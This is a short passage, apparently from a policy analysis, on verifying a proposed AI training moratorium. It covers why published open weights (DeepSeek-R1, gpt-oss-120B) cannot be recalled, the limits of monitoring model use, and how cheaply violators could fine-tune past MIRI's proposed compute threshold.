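Inspectors cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so people around the world already have models that MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to train again. Scher thinks the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier, so the open models available when a moratorium began would probably be much more capable than these two.

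Inspectors could monitor the use of a closed model by making sure that its weights never left a few guarded data centres. Scher and Thiergart think this may be the only chance to monitor every copy in use, and it is already too late for open models. Governments could make declared chips run only approved models, but the owner of a small unregistered cluster could still run any model.

Public weights also give violators a head start, because improving an existing model is often much cheaper than training a new one. Sixteen chips could reach MIRI's proposed limit for such further training, 10^23 FLOP, in six months, and 1,000 chips could reach it in three days. If the best open models become good enough at AI research, violators might not need to train anything at first. Inspectors could be fairly confident that nobody was training a much larger model without knowing whether someone was using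 a downloaded one to invent better methods.
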